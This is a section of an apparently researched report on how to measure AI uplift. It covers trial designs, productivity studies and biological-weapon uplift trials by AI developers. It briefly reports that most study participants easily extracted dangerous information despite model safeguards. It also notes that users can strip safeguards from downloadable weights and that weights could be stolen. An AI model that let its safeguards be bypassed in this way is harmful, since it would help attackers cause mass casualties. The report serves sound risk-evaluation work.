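Employers may be reluctant to withhold a tool from some teams for a whole trial. In a stepped-wedge trial, every group eventually gets the treatment, in a random order. The design got its name from a hepatitis B vaccine trial in the Gambia. Starting in 1986, health workers introduced the vaccine area by area, in random order, until it covered the whole country about four years later.

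A version with four sets of teams would look like this:

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | No AI | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Set B | No AI | No AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Set C | No AI | No AI | No AI | AI | AI |
| Set D | No AI | No AI | No AI | No AI | AI |

The months with AI come two months later on average than the months without it, so comparing the two sets directly would mix the assistant's effect with any change over time. If pass rates would rise by 2 points a month anyway, that comparison would overstate the assistant's effect by 4 points. Researchers therefore have to compare teams within the same month as well as each team with its own past. In month 5 every team has the assistant, so that month provides no direct comparison with working without AI.

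Promising access later may help with the problem METR had when people refused to work without AI, because waiting a few months is easier to accept than never getting it. But waiting teams can still get tips from teams that have started, or use a free chatbot.

Model updates make staged rollouts harder to interpret. Suppose set A's gain rises from 12 points to 18 in month 4, just after the provider updates the model. The improvement could come from practice or from the update. Set C starts that month with no practice, so an immediate gain of 18 points would suggest the update was responsible, while a gain of 12 would suggest practice was. However, set C may have learned from earlier users, which could also raise its initial gain. Researchers can separate these explanations only if they know when the model changed and how much the teams talk.

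Long trials are almost certain to overlap with the release of new models. The Center for Global Development (CGD) found that the planned length of AI trials in one economics registry averaged 11.3 months. At the recent pace of releases, that is longer than it takes for three generations of leading models to come out.

### Difference-in-differences

Companies often introduce software in stages for practical reasons, without randomizing the order. One of the practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called these rollouts an underused opportunity, because they cost researchers little and involve real workers. The usual method of analysis is difference-in-differences. Suppose the pass rate in teams that get the assistant rises from 42% to 58%, and in teams still waiting it rises from 38% to 42%:

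effect = (58 − 42) − (42 − 38) = 12 points

The comparison assumes that, without the assistant, the teams' results would have changed by the same amount, even if they started at different levels. Economists call this the parallel-trends assumption. It fails if managers give the assistant first to teams already improving or recovering from an unusually bad month. Researchers can check whether the teams' results moved together before the rollout, but not whether they would have continued to do so without the assistant.

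A subtler bias appears when groups start at different times. For many years, economists ran a single regression that adjusted for each group's usual level and for each month. This regression partly uses groups that already have the treatment as a comparison for groups that are just getting it. Suppose the assistant adds 5 points in its first month and 15 in its second, and nothing else changes:

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
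|---|---|---|---|
| Early team, starts in month 2 | 40% | 45% | 55% |
| Late team, starts in month 3 | 40% | 40% | 45% |

When the early team starts using the assistant, its pass rate rises 5 points relative to the late team's, which is a correct estimate of the effect. When the late team starts, its pass rate also rises 5 points, but the early team's rises 10 in the same month, so the assistant seems to lower the late team's pass rate by 5 points. The regression averages the two comparisons and gives an estimate of zero, while the true average effect over the three team-months with the assistant is about 8 points.

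If effects differ between early and late starters but don't grow over time, the regression still weights them partly by when each group started, so its result may not be the average effect for any group of interest. Newer methods avoid both problems by comparing each group only with groups that are still waiting or never start. These methods are especially important for studying LLMs, because users improve with practice and later starters often get a better model.

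### AI for customer support agents

The best-known staged rollout of an LLM was at a large American business software company. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 of the company's customer support agents, most of them in the Philippines. The LLM assistant suggested replies and linked to technical documents. It used a GPT model from OpenAI, further trained on the company's support chats. Most of the rollout took place in the autumn and winter of 2020–21, about two years before ChatGPT came out.

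Only two people could train agents to use the assistant, and the company had a limited budget, so access spread slowly. Managers chose who went first and tried not to send a whole team to training at once. The average share of a team with access rose from 5% in October 2020 to about 70% in January 2021.

Access to the assistant raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15%. A simpler analysis that didn't adjust for differences between agents gave 24%. The adjustment matters because agents who got the assistant were solving 2.0 problems an hour before they had it, compared with 1.7 for agents who never got it.

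Effects that grow over time probably didn't distort this result much. Productivity jumped in the first month, rose slightly in the second and then stayed level, and newer statistical methods mostly gave larger estimates. Agents who started early may have used a different version of the model from those who started late, but their gains were similar. A small randomized pilot also gave similar results, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't identify its control group, so they compared its 22 treated agents with other agents.

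Spillovers are harder to rule out. Agents handled their chats alone, but they worked in teams whose managers gave weekly advice, so agents still waiting for access could have picked up better replies. That would make the 15% too low. To check whether managers' choices affected the result, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also estimated the gain using the date an agent's *team* first got access. This raised the estimated gain from 0.30 to 0.55 problems an hour. Spillovers could account for part of the larger estimate, because this method counts anything an agent gained from colleagues' access as an effect of the agent's own access.

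The assistant also spread knowledge directly, because its developer had trained it to favour the replies of the company's best agents. The least skilled fifth of agents gained 36%, while the most skilled gained nothing. This spillover is part of the product's effect, but it could also weaken later versions. The best agents increasingly followed the assistant's suggestions, so they may contribute fewer new solutions for it to learn from.

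A later randomized experiment supports some of these findings. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant based on Alibaba's Qwen models with support agents for the company's shopping site. Alibaba randomly chose which individual agents got the assistant, so the result doesn't depend on the assumption of parallel trends. About 84% of agents worked entirely from home, which probably limited the sharing of tips. Agents with the assistant finished chats faster and got better customer ratings, but their customers were about as likely as other agents' customers to return with the same problem within three days. Weaker agents again gained the most, and the top fifth got lower ratings and more repeat contacts.

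### The Penda Health studies

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a supervised internship. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the patient's record as the clinician writes it, and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Two studies in 2025 randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without it.

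*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on the earlier trial, which OpenAI funded and helped analyse. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports on the later trial, which received funding from the Gates Foundation.

| | Earlier study | Later trial |
|---|---|---|
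| Dates in 2025 | 30 January to 18 April | 22 April to 16 July |
| Clinicians | 106 | 103 |
| Size | 39,849 visits | 9,691 patients |
| Main outcome | Errors in a sample of records, as judged by doctors who didn't know the groups | Treatment failure within 14 days, such as returning with unresolved symptoms |
| Result | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with AI | Failure in 2.2% of patients with AI and 2.0% without; adjusted odds ratio 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08) |

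The tool clearly improved what clinicians wrote down, and the later trial also found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the records. Neither study showed that patients recovered better. The later trial was designed to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

In the later trial, the raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI, but the adjusted odds ratio favoured AI. One likely reason is that the two groups of clinicians were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic contributed 585 control patients and 90 AI patients, and another contributed 401 control patients and 1,088 AI patients. With about 50 clinicians in each group, chance can easily produce such imbalances, and the result depends on how well the analysis corrects for them.

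In both studies, clinicians with and without AI worked in the same clinics. One clinician in the earlier study reported that better notes had "a ripple effect on non users of AI". Consistent with this, the median note in the control group grew from about 400 characters to 490. If colleagues with AI caused all of this growth, the tool's effect on note length at the end was 200 characters, not the measured 110.

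There is also evidence against a large spillover. AI Consult ran silently for the control group, so researchers could see how often it would have raised an alert. The share of visits whose first check gave a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with AI, but stayed at 45–50% among the controls. The controls' notes got longer, but they seem to have made as many of the mistakes that the tool is designed to flag as before.

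The later trial began in the same network four days after the earlier study ended, so some of its control clinicians had probably just spent weeks using AI Consult. If they kept the good habits that the earlier study detected, the later trial would underestimate the tool's effect. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may also have shared their reasoning with each other, which would have the same result.

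Randomizing whole clinics would have limited the sharing but made the effective sample size much smaller. In the later trial, the design effect was assumed to be 1.5 with about 90 patients per clinician, which implies r ≈ 0.006. On that assumption, the 9,347 patients in the analysis give an effective sample size of about 6,200. If patients at the same clinic were as alike as patients of the same clinician, randomizing the 16 clinics would have raised the design effect to 4.3 and reduced the effective sample size to about 2,200.

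The earlier study also shows how a rollout and an update can overlap. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in February, with an interval that included zero, and 13% from March. Over this period Penda rewrote the tool's instructions, made it faster and began coaching clinicians to use it, while the clinicians gained practice. The comparison with controls is fair in each period, but it can't show which of these changes mattered.

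### When individual gains don't add up

Suppose the 200 analysts compete for 40 promotions, so each has a 20% chance. If half of them get an assistant that makes their work look better, their chance might rise to 30% while everyone else's falls to 10%. A trial would find a gain of 20 points, although the number of promotions hasn't changed. If everyone had the assistant, each analyst's chance would again be 20%.

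Economists call it displacement when helping some people comes at the expense of others. Bruno Crépon and colleagues measured it in a 2013 study of a French programme that helped young, educated people find work. They randomly assigned 235 local labour markets to offer the programme to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of eligible jobseekers, then randomly chose who got it. After eight months, people in the programme were more likely to have a stable job than people in the same area who weren't. But part of this gain came at the expense of jobseekers outside the programme, especially where jobs were scarce. The gains also faded, and the overall benefit was very small. An ordinary trial within each area would have made the programme look much better than it was.

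AI that writes better job applications could work the same way. Displacement matters less when AI helps people produce something new, but another step in the process may then limit total output. If analysts write reports twice as fast and one manager has to approve them all, the firm may publish no more than before. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a field experiment with Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot, in which the total number of documents workers produced didn't change. The effects on meetings and teamwork were minimal, even in teams where more colleagues had access. Document counts don't measure quality, but the result suggests that multiplying the time saved on one task by the number of employees can overstate the overall gain.

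Evidence from whole labour markets points the same way, at least for early chatbots. In 2025 the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations to official records of pay and hours. Using difference-in-differences, they found no significant effect of chatbots on pay or hours and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Users reported saving about 3% of their time, much less than the gains in many trials. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, so they don't cover the coding agents that arrived later.

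Difference-in-differences also can't detect an effect that reaches everyone equally. If AI lowered pay by 2% for users and non-users alike, the method would estimate an effect of zero. The customer support study has the same limitation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the company might respond to more productive novices by hiring more of them, or by replacing agents with better AI. They had no data on wages or total hiring. CGD argues that finding economy-wide effects requires combining trials with models of the whole economy, but those models depend on assumptions about how firms will respond.

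Repeating the French design with LLMs would be difficult because researchers can't keep chatbots out of some towns, as the government could with its programme. They could still randomize something narrower, such as the share of local jobseekers who get a paid subscription and training, and measure how the other jobseekers fare. This would measure the displacement caused by better access, but not the displacement caused by the chatbots that everyone already has.

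## Rare harms and malicious users

The average effect of an AI assistant is a good guide to productivity, because an employer who buys it for 200 analysts gets 200 times the average gain, but it is a poor guide to catastrophic misuse. Suppose a chatbot makes no difference to 998 of every 1,000 people but enables the other two to make a biological weapon. The average success rate rises by only 0.2 percentage points, which almost no trial could detect, yet those two people could kill a great many others. Paskov and colleagues observe that policy decisions often depend on rare or adversarial behaviour rather than average effects.

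### When nobody succeeds

Surgeons face a similar problem when they judge whether a new operation is safe. During the boom in keyhole surgery, some surgeons reported series of operations with no deaths or complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them that a complication nobody has seen yet may still be possible. They recommended the rule of three: if an event has not occurred among n patients, the upper 95% limit for its true rate is about 3/n, as long as n is more than 30.

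The rule follows from the chance of seeing nothing. If each person has a probability p of succeeding at a dangerous task, the chance that all n people fail is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

| Participants, all of whom fail | Upper 95% limit for the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% (exact, because the rule is inaccurate for so few people) |
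| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If 60 people use a chatbot and none completes the task, the true success rate could still be 5%. The upper limit is slightly higher in an ordinary two-sided interval. *single event*, a teaching note from the University of York, sets it at the success rate that would give a 2.5% chance of seeing no successes, which is about 6% for 60 people.

The calculation treats the participants as a random sample of the people of concern, so 60 failures by undergraduates provide little information about trained biologists. It also puts an upper bound only on the success rate with AI, not on the uplift. Measuring uplift takes far more people when successes are rare. A trial would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 1% to 2%.

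### Ruling out a harmful effect

Trials with few successes usually find "no significant uplift", which readers can mistake for "no uplift". Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, warned doctors about this mistake, which they considered a far greater problem than exaggerating the importance of significant results. In the Active Site trial, slightly fewer people completed the core tasks with LLMs than without. But *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that the trial had only a 73% chance of detecting even a tripling of the odds of success.

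Researchers can use an equivalence test to show that an effect is negligible. In the usual procedure (Lakens, 2017), they choose the smallest effect that would matter, in either direction, before the study. They conclude that any effect is negligible only if the data rule out effects at least that large. A safety study needs only the upper limit, because a chatbot that makes attackers less successful is not a danger. As in a non-inferiority trial, the researchers fix the margin in advance, but here the whole 95% interval has to lie below it.

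Suppose the task in the invented trial is dangerous and the margin is 5 percentage points. The interval runs from about −2 to +26 points, so the trial has not ruled out a harmful effect. The table compares this with the Active Site result and two larger imaginary trials. (Active Site did not set such a margin, so its row is only an illustration.)

| Trial | Estimated uplift (95% interval) | Significant uplift? | Uplift of 5 points ruled out? |
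|---|---|---|---|
| Invented trial, 100 people per group | +12 (−2 to +26) | No | No |
| Active Site, core tasks | −1.4 (−9.9 to +6.9) | No | No |
| 2,000 people per group | +1 (−2 to +4) | No | Yes |
| 10,000 people per group | +3 (+1.6 to +4.4) | Yes | Yes |

The first three trials find "no significant uplift", but only the third is reassuring. The fourth detects a real uplift that is smaller than the margin.

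Ruling out even a modest uplift takes a large trial. If the assistant truly makes no difference and 40% of each group pass, the trial needs about 1,500 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out an uplift of 5 percentage points. If the assistant truly adds 2 points, it needs about 4,200 per group.

Choosing the margin is harder than doing the calculation. If 20 people a year attempted an attack, a rise of 5 percentage points in their success rate would mean one more successful attack a year. That might be tolerable for petty fraud, but not for a weapon that could cause a pandemic. With a margin of 0.1 percentage points and a control success rate of 0.1%, a trial would need about 16,000 people per group. Equivalence tests are therefore practical for harms that many people attempt and some succeed in causing, but for catastrophic harms they mainly show how large an increase in risk a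 small trial can't rule out.

A badly run trial can also make an equivalence test too easy to pass, because non-compliance shrinks the difference between the groups. If using AI adds 8 points but the share of participants using it is only 60 percentage points higher in the AI group, the expected difference is 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 points, and a large enough trial would show that this is below the 5-point margin. Unlike researchers who hope to find an effect, a developer who hopes to find none has no reason to prevent non-compliance, so an equivalence test needs independent checks on who used AI.

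### How developers' trials have informed decisions

Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Opus 4 included a small trial on biological weapons. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 contractors had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring one. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

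The group with Claude scored about 2.5 times as high. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company could not rule out that the model gave the level of help its policy treats as dangerous, so it released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, called ASL-3. Zhang and colleagues describe the trial as one factor in that decision and criticise such trials for their extremely small samples. The small sample mattered less than usual here because the company responded to uncertainty by adding safeguards.

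The Future of Life Institute's index listed no human uplift trials for the other six developers it examined, although OpenAI and Meta had published human studies of earlier models. In Meta's 2024 study, 62 volunteers from its own staff, half of them experienced in offensive security, attempted one simulated hacking challenge with only the internet and then a different one with Llama 3 405B as well. Meta reported no significant uplift for either group, and it released the model's weights for anyone to download. Everyone worked without the model first, and the two challenges differed, so practice or a difference in difficulty could have hidden an effect or created a false one.

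In 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in two trials with biologists who had doctoral-level training but no background in weapons or defence. In the virology trial, participants with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors in their protocols, compared with 6.6 for an earlier group with Opus 4.6. Neither group came close to Anthropic's threshold of fewer than 1.8.

A threshold on the average number of errors is a poor way to detect a rare danger. If 11 participants made five critical errors each and the twelfth wrote a protocol with none, the average would still be 4.6, well above the threshold. The best result, which Anthropic also reported, had two critical errors and is more informative about the most capable users.

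The other trial had a more suitable threshold. Ten participants each had up to 16 hours to plan a biological catastrophe with the model's help. A single credible plan that the model had substantially improved would have counted as notable, unless earlier models had produced similar results. Graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. But even if 5% of such people could produce one, a trial with ten participants would have a 60% chance (0.95^10) of finding none.

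The June 2026 tests of Claude Mythos 5 used teams as well as individuals. Anthropic formed five teams, each with a biologist, an operational expert and a skilled LLM user, and asked them to plan a biological catastrophe. All five plans had critical gaps. In a separate chemistry trial, seven chemists had the model and three had only the internet.

Anthropic got its strongest warning sign from a beneficial task, protecting a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with an LLM expert and Mythos 5. Two of the three generalist teams did better than all the specialist teams, which suggested that the model could make up for scarce expertise. If all six teams had been equally good, this would have happened by chance 20% of the time, so the result doesn't show that generalists were better, but it is evidence against a large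 advantage for specialists. In a later Anthropic exercise with five teams and Claude Mythos 5.1, the specialists were slightly ahead, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart.

Anthropic let only vetted users use Mythos 5's advanced biology capabilities. It judged the catastrophic risk from novel weapons to be low, but higher than for any previous model and very uncertain. It later concluded that Mythos 5.1 did not cross its threshold for novel weapons, but kept the same restrictions.

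An outside review, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, points out that this conclusion depends mostly on weaknesses people noticed in the model while trying to misuse it. Such judgements can vary widely. On Anthropic's scale from 0 to 4, two chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0.

### Stand-in attackers

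Researchers can't recruit terrorists, so they recruit students, contractors or scientists. These people differ from real attackers in motives, skills and resources, which can bias a study in either direction.

Participants in the Active Site trial could not study the tasks at home, post questions online or ask anyone for help. A determined attacker could do all three, but would also have to get equipment and materials without attracting attention and get past any safety filters. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* warns against using its results as a worst-case estimate.

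Safety filters may be a weaker obstacle than they appear. In the computer-based biology study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information from the models despite their safeguards.

Paying people for success could bring their motivation closer to an attacker's. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* considers this, but warns that high pay may attract people who care mainly about the money or pressure others into taking part. Rewards also give the control group a reason to cheat by using AI. Zhang and colleagues paid most participants in their written tasks by the hour, with no bonus for good results. They argue that this gave participants little incentive to use AI secretly, but it also gave them little reason to keep trying when a task became frustrating.

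Using teams, as Anthropic did, makes a study more realistic if the concern is an organised group. It also reduces the sample size, because 15 people in five teams give only five results. If none of the five teams succeeds, the upper 95% confidence limit for their success rate is 45%.

### Routes that nobody tested

A study has to define a task, but an attacker can choose among several. Suppose there are five routes to the same harm, and an assistant adds 15 percentage points to the chance of success on one of them and nothing on the others. The average uplift is 3 points, which is below a 5-point margin, but an attacker who picks the right route gains 15. A study that tests only one route, chosen at random, has an 80% chance of picking one where the assistant doesn't help.

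Expert A in the RAND interviews likewise said that a study finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule out uplift on others. Testing every route would be expensive, and researchers can't be sure they have listed them all. They can ask specialists which routes they expect AI to help with most and test those first. They can also let participants choose their own approach, as Anthropic did in its planning trials, but participants then produce different kinds of plans, which are harder to compare.

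Cybersecurity researchers also have to build a realistic target. Expert N, who was working on a study with stand-in attackers, worried that the study's simulated networks might not resemble real ones, in which case "who cares about the uplift that's given?" Uplift measured on an artificial network could be too high if the network's weaknesses appear often in models' training data, or too low if it lacks the careless mistakes people make on real networks.

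### Ethical limits on realistic tasks

More realistic tasks are more informative, but also more dangerous. Active Site had participants produce a harmless virus. An institutional review board, a committee that reviews research on people, approved the trial. Experts in biosecurity, virology and national security advised on the design and authorised publication of the results after considering the risks.

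*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues that a task must also be safe when people do it wrong, because beginners make mistakes. It therefore rules out materials that are harmless separately but hazardous when combined, even if the instructions never call for combining them. It also recommends watching participants at all times and seeking ethical review even when the law doesn't require it.

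Planning studies can cover more dangerous subjects because nobody carries out the plans. But a good plan is dangerous to share, and writing one is much easier than following it. Anthropic stresses that even if its virology protocol got a perfect score, a large gap would remain between the protocol and a successful experiment. Planning studies therefore test knowledge of dangerous tasks, while laboratory studies test practical skill on harmless ones. No study can ethically test practical skill on dangerous tasks, so estimates of the real risk depend partly on judgement.

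### Watching for harm after release

Medical researchers choose the size of a trial mainly to show whether a treatment works, so they don't expect trials to find every rare side effect. *Rule of three* (2008), a post on a biostatistics blog, explains that detecting rare harms takes reliable surveillance after approval.

The RotaShield vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants, had a rare harm that was confirmed only after approval. In trials before approval, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants had a dangerous bowel blockage, compared with 1 of 4,633 infants who got a placebo, but the difference was not statistically significant. The United States approved the vaccine in August 1998. By July 1999 officials had received 15 reports of the blockage and recommended suspending use of the vaccine, and the manufacturer withdrew it that October. Later studies estimated the risk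 at about 1 in 10,000.

Surveillance worked because doctors could see the harm, records showed which infants had received the vaccine, and officials could stop its use. AI developers often lack at least one of these:

| What surveillance needs | Vaccine | Model on the provider's servers | Model with downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible events | Sick infants go to hospital | Attackers hide their preparations | Attackers hide their preparations |
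| Traceable exposure | Vaccination records | Provider's logs, unless attackers spread their work across accounts or companies | Usually none |
| A reversible decision | Officials can stop vaccinations | Provider can add filters or withdraw the model | Copies remain in use |

Unlike a vaccine manufacturer, a provider that runs a model on its own servers may notice an attempt to cause harm before anyone gets hurt. Anthropic looks for misuse of its models, rewards people who find ways around its filters, and prepares to respond quickly to new workarounds. Counting attempts also provides more data than counting successful attacks. But if an attacker asks several companies' models for different parts of a plan, each company may see only harmless questions.

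Releasing a model's weights for download removes most of these protections. Anyone can run the model privately, so no provider sees the conversations. Users can also remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies. *STREAM (ChemBio)* therefore regards careful testing as especially important before such releases. A hosted model could lose the same protections if someone stole its weights. Anthropic thinks a sophisticated, well-resourced state that tried hard could have a significant chance of getting access to Mythos 5 without its safeguards.

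Surveillance also fails if the company holding the evidence hides it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives the example of the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. AI providers hold most of the evidence about how people use their models, so outsiders may need access to check it.

Even perfect surveillance detects harm only after it occurs, which matters more for AI misuse than for most medicines. Officials learned about RotaShield's harm from a small number of sick infants, but if the first visible sign of AI misuse is a pandemic, it comes far too late. Surveillance is therefore a good way to find frequent, limited harms such as fraud, but it can help with catastrophic misuse only by detecting attempts.

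### Trials that take longer than releases

In a post for METR, Righetti draws several lessons from the Active Site trial, the first being that careful trials take longer than commercial schedules allow. AI companies typically plan to release a model a few days to a few weeks after training ends. The Active Site trial took far longer, and companies released four leading models while it was running.

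Righetti therefore proposes that developers keep using benchmarks to test each model, while researchers run trials about twice a year to check whether the benchmarks still accurately reflect what people can do. The trial cost $1.9 million. Companies could share the cost of future trials, or government institutes could pay for them. Righetti considers the shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can organise the work, a greater obstacle than money.

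The proposal depends on developers being able to reverse a release, at least in part. If a trial shows that a hosted model is more dangerous than expected, its developer can tighten the safeguards. Righetti thinks a few months of higher risk may be acceptable if misuse is unlikely, but not if the possible damage is too great or the next trial is too far away.

Even with trials twice a year, results for a new model could take 14 months to be published. Active Site finished its sessions in August 2025 and published its paper almost six months later. At that pace, if a model were released just after one trial began, it could take six months for the next trial to start, two months to run it and another six to publish the results. Researchers could shorten the wait for developers and governments by giving them the main results before publication.

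To tighten safeguards quickly, companies also need to have them ready. Righetti notes that filters for dangerous requests probably took teams of engineers months to build, and wants companies to develop them before a trial shows they are needed. Using the filters early would give developers time to find weaknesses and to adjust them so that they block fewer legitimate scientific questions. Companies should also decide in advance which trial results would make them act.

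The Active Site trial tested only one kind of threat, a novice trying to do laboratory work. Righetti expects studies of expert teams designing new weapons to be much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define. These studies would also need stricter oversight. Righetti wants researchers to start pilots now, so that they can improve the methods before anyone needs the results.

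No part of this schedule works for downloadable weights, because a trial that finishes after the release can't change the decision to release them. A developer could instead offer the model only on its own servers while researchers test it, and publish the weights afterwards if the results are reassuring. The trial would have to include people who can modify the model and remove its safeguards, since real users will be able to do both. It would still miss any improvements that others make after the weights are public.

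## Reporting standards and combining results across studies

A trial can inform a decision only if readers know what the researchers did and how the result fits with other evidence. Published reports often leave this unclear. For example, a team that measures five outcomes may report only the one that reached statistical significance, which could have happened by chance.

Medical researchers guard against this by pre-registering their trials, which means publishing the main outcome, sample size and planned analysis before they see any results. They also use two checklists, SPIRIT for the protocol written before the trial and CONSORT for the report written afterwards. CONSORT dates from 1996. The latest version, *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), requires researchers to report, for example, how they assigned people to groups and how many dropped out.

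If the Active Site team had not registered a main outcome, it could have led with the finding that LLM users grew cells sooner, instead of the lack of a clear difference on the three core tasks.

### Do registration and checklists improve trials?

The evidence that registration helps is suggestive. In a 2015 study, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when registration became a requirement, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Only 2 of the 25 later trials did. Registration probably stopped some teams from reporting whichever outcome looked best, but existing treatments may also have become harder to improve on.

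Registration works only if someone compares the report with the plan. Ben Goldacre's team did this for 67 trials in five leading medical journals, all of which endorsed CONSORT, and found that only nine had reported their outcomes properly.

In 2012, Lucy Turner and colleagues reviewed studies of whether CONSORT improves reporting, covering 16,604 trials in total. Reports in journals that endorsed the checklist were more complete on 25 of 27 measures, but only five of the differences were statistically significant. Better journals may also attract better reports, which could explain some of the difference. A completely reported trial can still be flawed, although complete reporting makes the flaws easier to find.

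### What the AI checklists add and miss

*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) added 14 items to CONSORT for trials of medical AI. This extension, CONSORT-AI, requires researchers to state which version of the system they tested and whether it changed, what data went into it, how people interacted with it and what errors it made. Its companion, SPIRIT-AI, covers similar details in trial protocols.

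Researchers follow the extension unevenly. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* found that the median trial of medical AI covered 90% of the required items, although only 10 of 65 trials said they had used CONSORT-AI. Reporting is worse in trials of generative AI. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) audited 74 trial reports, nearly all about LLMs. It counted an item only if a report covered every part of it, which partly explains the low figures below. The last column gives a possible meaning for each item in an uplift study.

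| CONSORT-AI item | Reports that fully covered it | Equivalent in an uplift study |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the AI | 23% | Dated model version and any updates during the trial |
| How researchers obtained and selected inputs | 12% | What participants typed and uploaded |
| Handling of poor-quality inputs | 0% | What happened after vague or mistaken requests |
| Human-AI interaction and the skill it required | 34% | Participants' training and experience with AI |
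| Analysis of errors | 36% | Wrong answers and refusals |
| Access to the AI or its code | 42% | Whether other researchers can still use the same model |

The nine reports that cited CONSORT-AI covered 64% of the items that applied to them, compared with 47% for the rest. Careful teams may be more likely to cite the checklist, so this doesn't show that the checklist caused the difference. Reports that cited it were not clearly more or less likely to state the version of the AI used.

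Some CONSORT-AI items fit LLMs badly because the guideline was written with systems that analyse data such as scans in mind, where researchers can set a minimum image quality in advance. In a chatbot study, participants write the inputs as they go, and a vague request is part of what the study measures. It would be more useful to report the instructions participants received and a sample of their conversations.

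Ko and colleagues also point out that no item covers three influences on an LLM's answers: hidden instructions from the provider or researchers, settings such as the degree of randomness, and how people accessed the model. Someone using a phone app with web search may get different answers from someone using the same model through a bare programming interface. Only 27% of the reports included the hidden instructions.

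### Standards for AI evaluations

*STREAM (ChemBio)* fills some of these gaps, but only for benchmarks. Its 28 criteria cover details such as the exact model version, which safety filters were on, how graders worked and what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. There were seven criteria that none of the three reports met, even partly. For example, none gave a sample question or fully described how the developer had prompted the model.

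Such details can change a conclusion. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which models pick one correct answer. On the version the test's designers recommend, in which models have to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%, so the easier version may have hidden a real improvement.

STREAM's criteria don't apply to human uplift studies. An appendix offers preliminary advice on reporting these studies, based on interviews with practitioners. It recommends describing how researchers chose the task and recruited participants, what they did to prevent cheating, and what effects the study was large enough to detect. But these recommendations aren't part of the grading, so a developer could meet all 28 criteria without describing its human trial.

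Two other documents also don't cover uplift studies. Draft guidance from NIST, the American standards agency, which was open for comment until March 2026, covers automated benchmarks. *Position* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for comparing AI with people, whereas uplift studies compare people who have AI with people who don't.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* is the most complete standard for uplift studies, with 33 guidelines. Many adapt medical practice, such as registering a single main outcome. Others are more specific to AI, such as giving both groups the same interface apart from the AI, looking for harms like lost skills, and disclosing any support from the company whose product is being tested.

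Kelly and colleagues also provide a template for stating a result in one sentence, with blanks for the people and task, the AI access, the effect and its interval, the outcome, the comparison, the period and the limits of the claim. For the invented trial, it could read:

*Among junior analysts doing this task, assignment to this version of the assistant caused an estimated change of +12 percentage points (95% interval −2 to +26) in the pass rate, compared with a search engine without AI, over one day; applying the result to other analysts, tasks, assistants or times requires further evidence.*

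A headline such as "AI makes analysts 30% more successful" (52 / 40 = 1.3) would leave most of the template's blanks empty. However, the template's word "caused" is too strong when the interval includes zero, so "was followed by" or a plain statement of the estimate would be safer here.

Nobody has yet shown that following the guidelines produces better studies. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge this, and say the framework needs expert review and pilot testing before people rely on it to design or judge research. They resist offering a shorter version because a gap in one area can undermine the rest. That is reasonable in principle, but a small team may ignore a list of 33 requirements.

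### Is 0.005 the right threshold?

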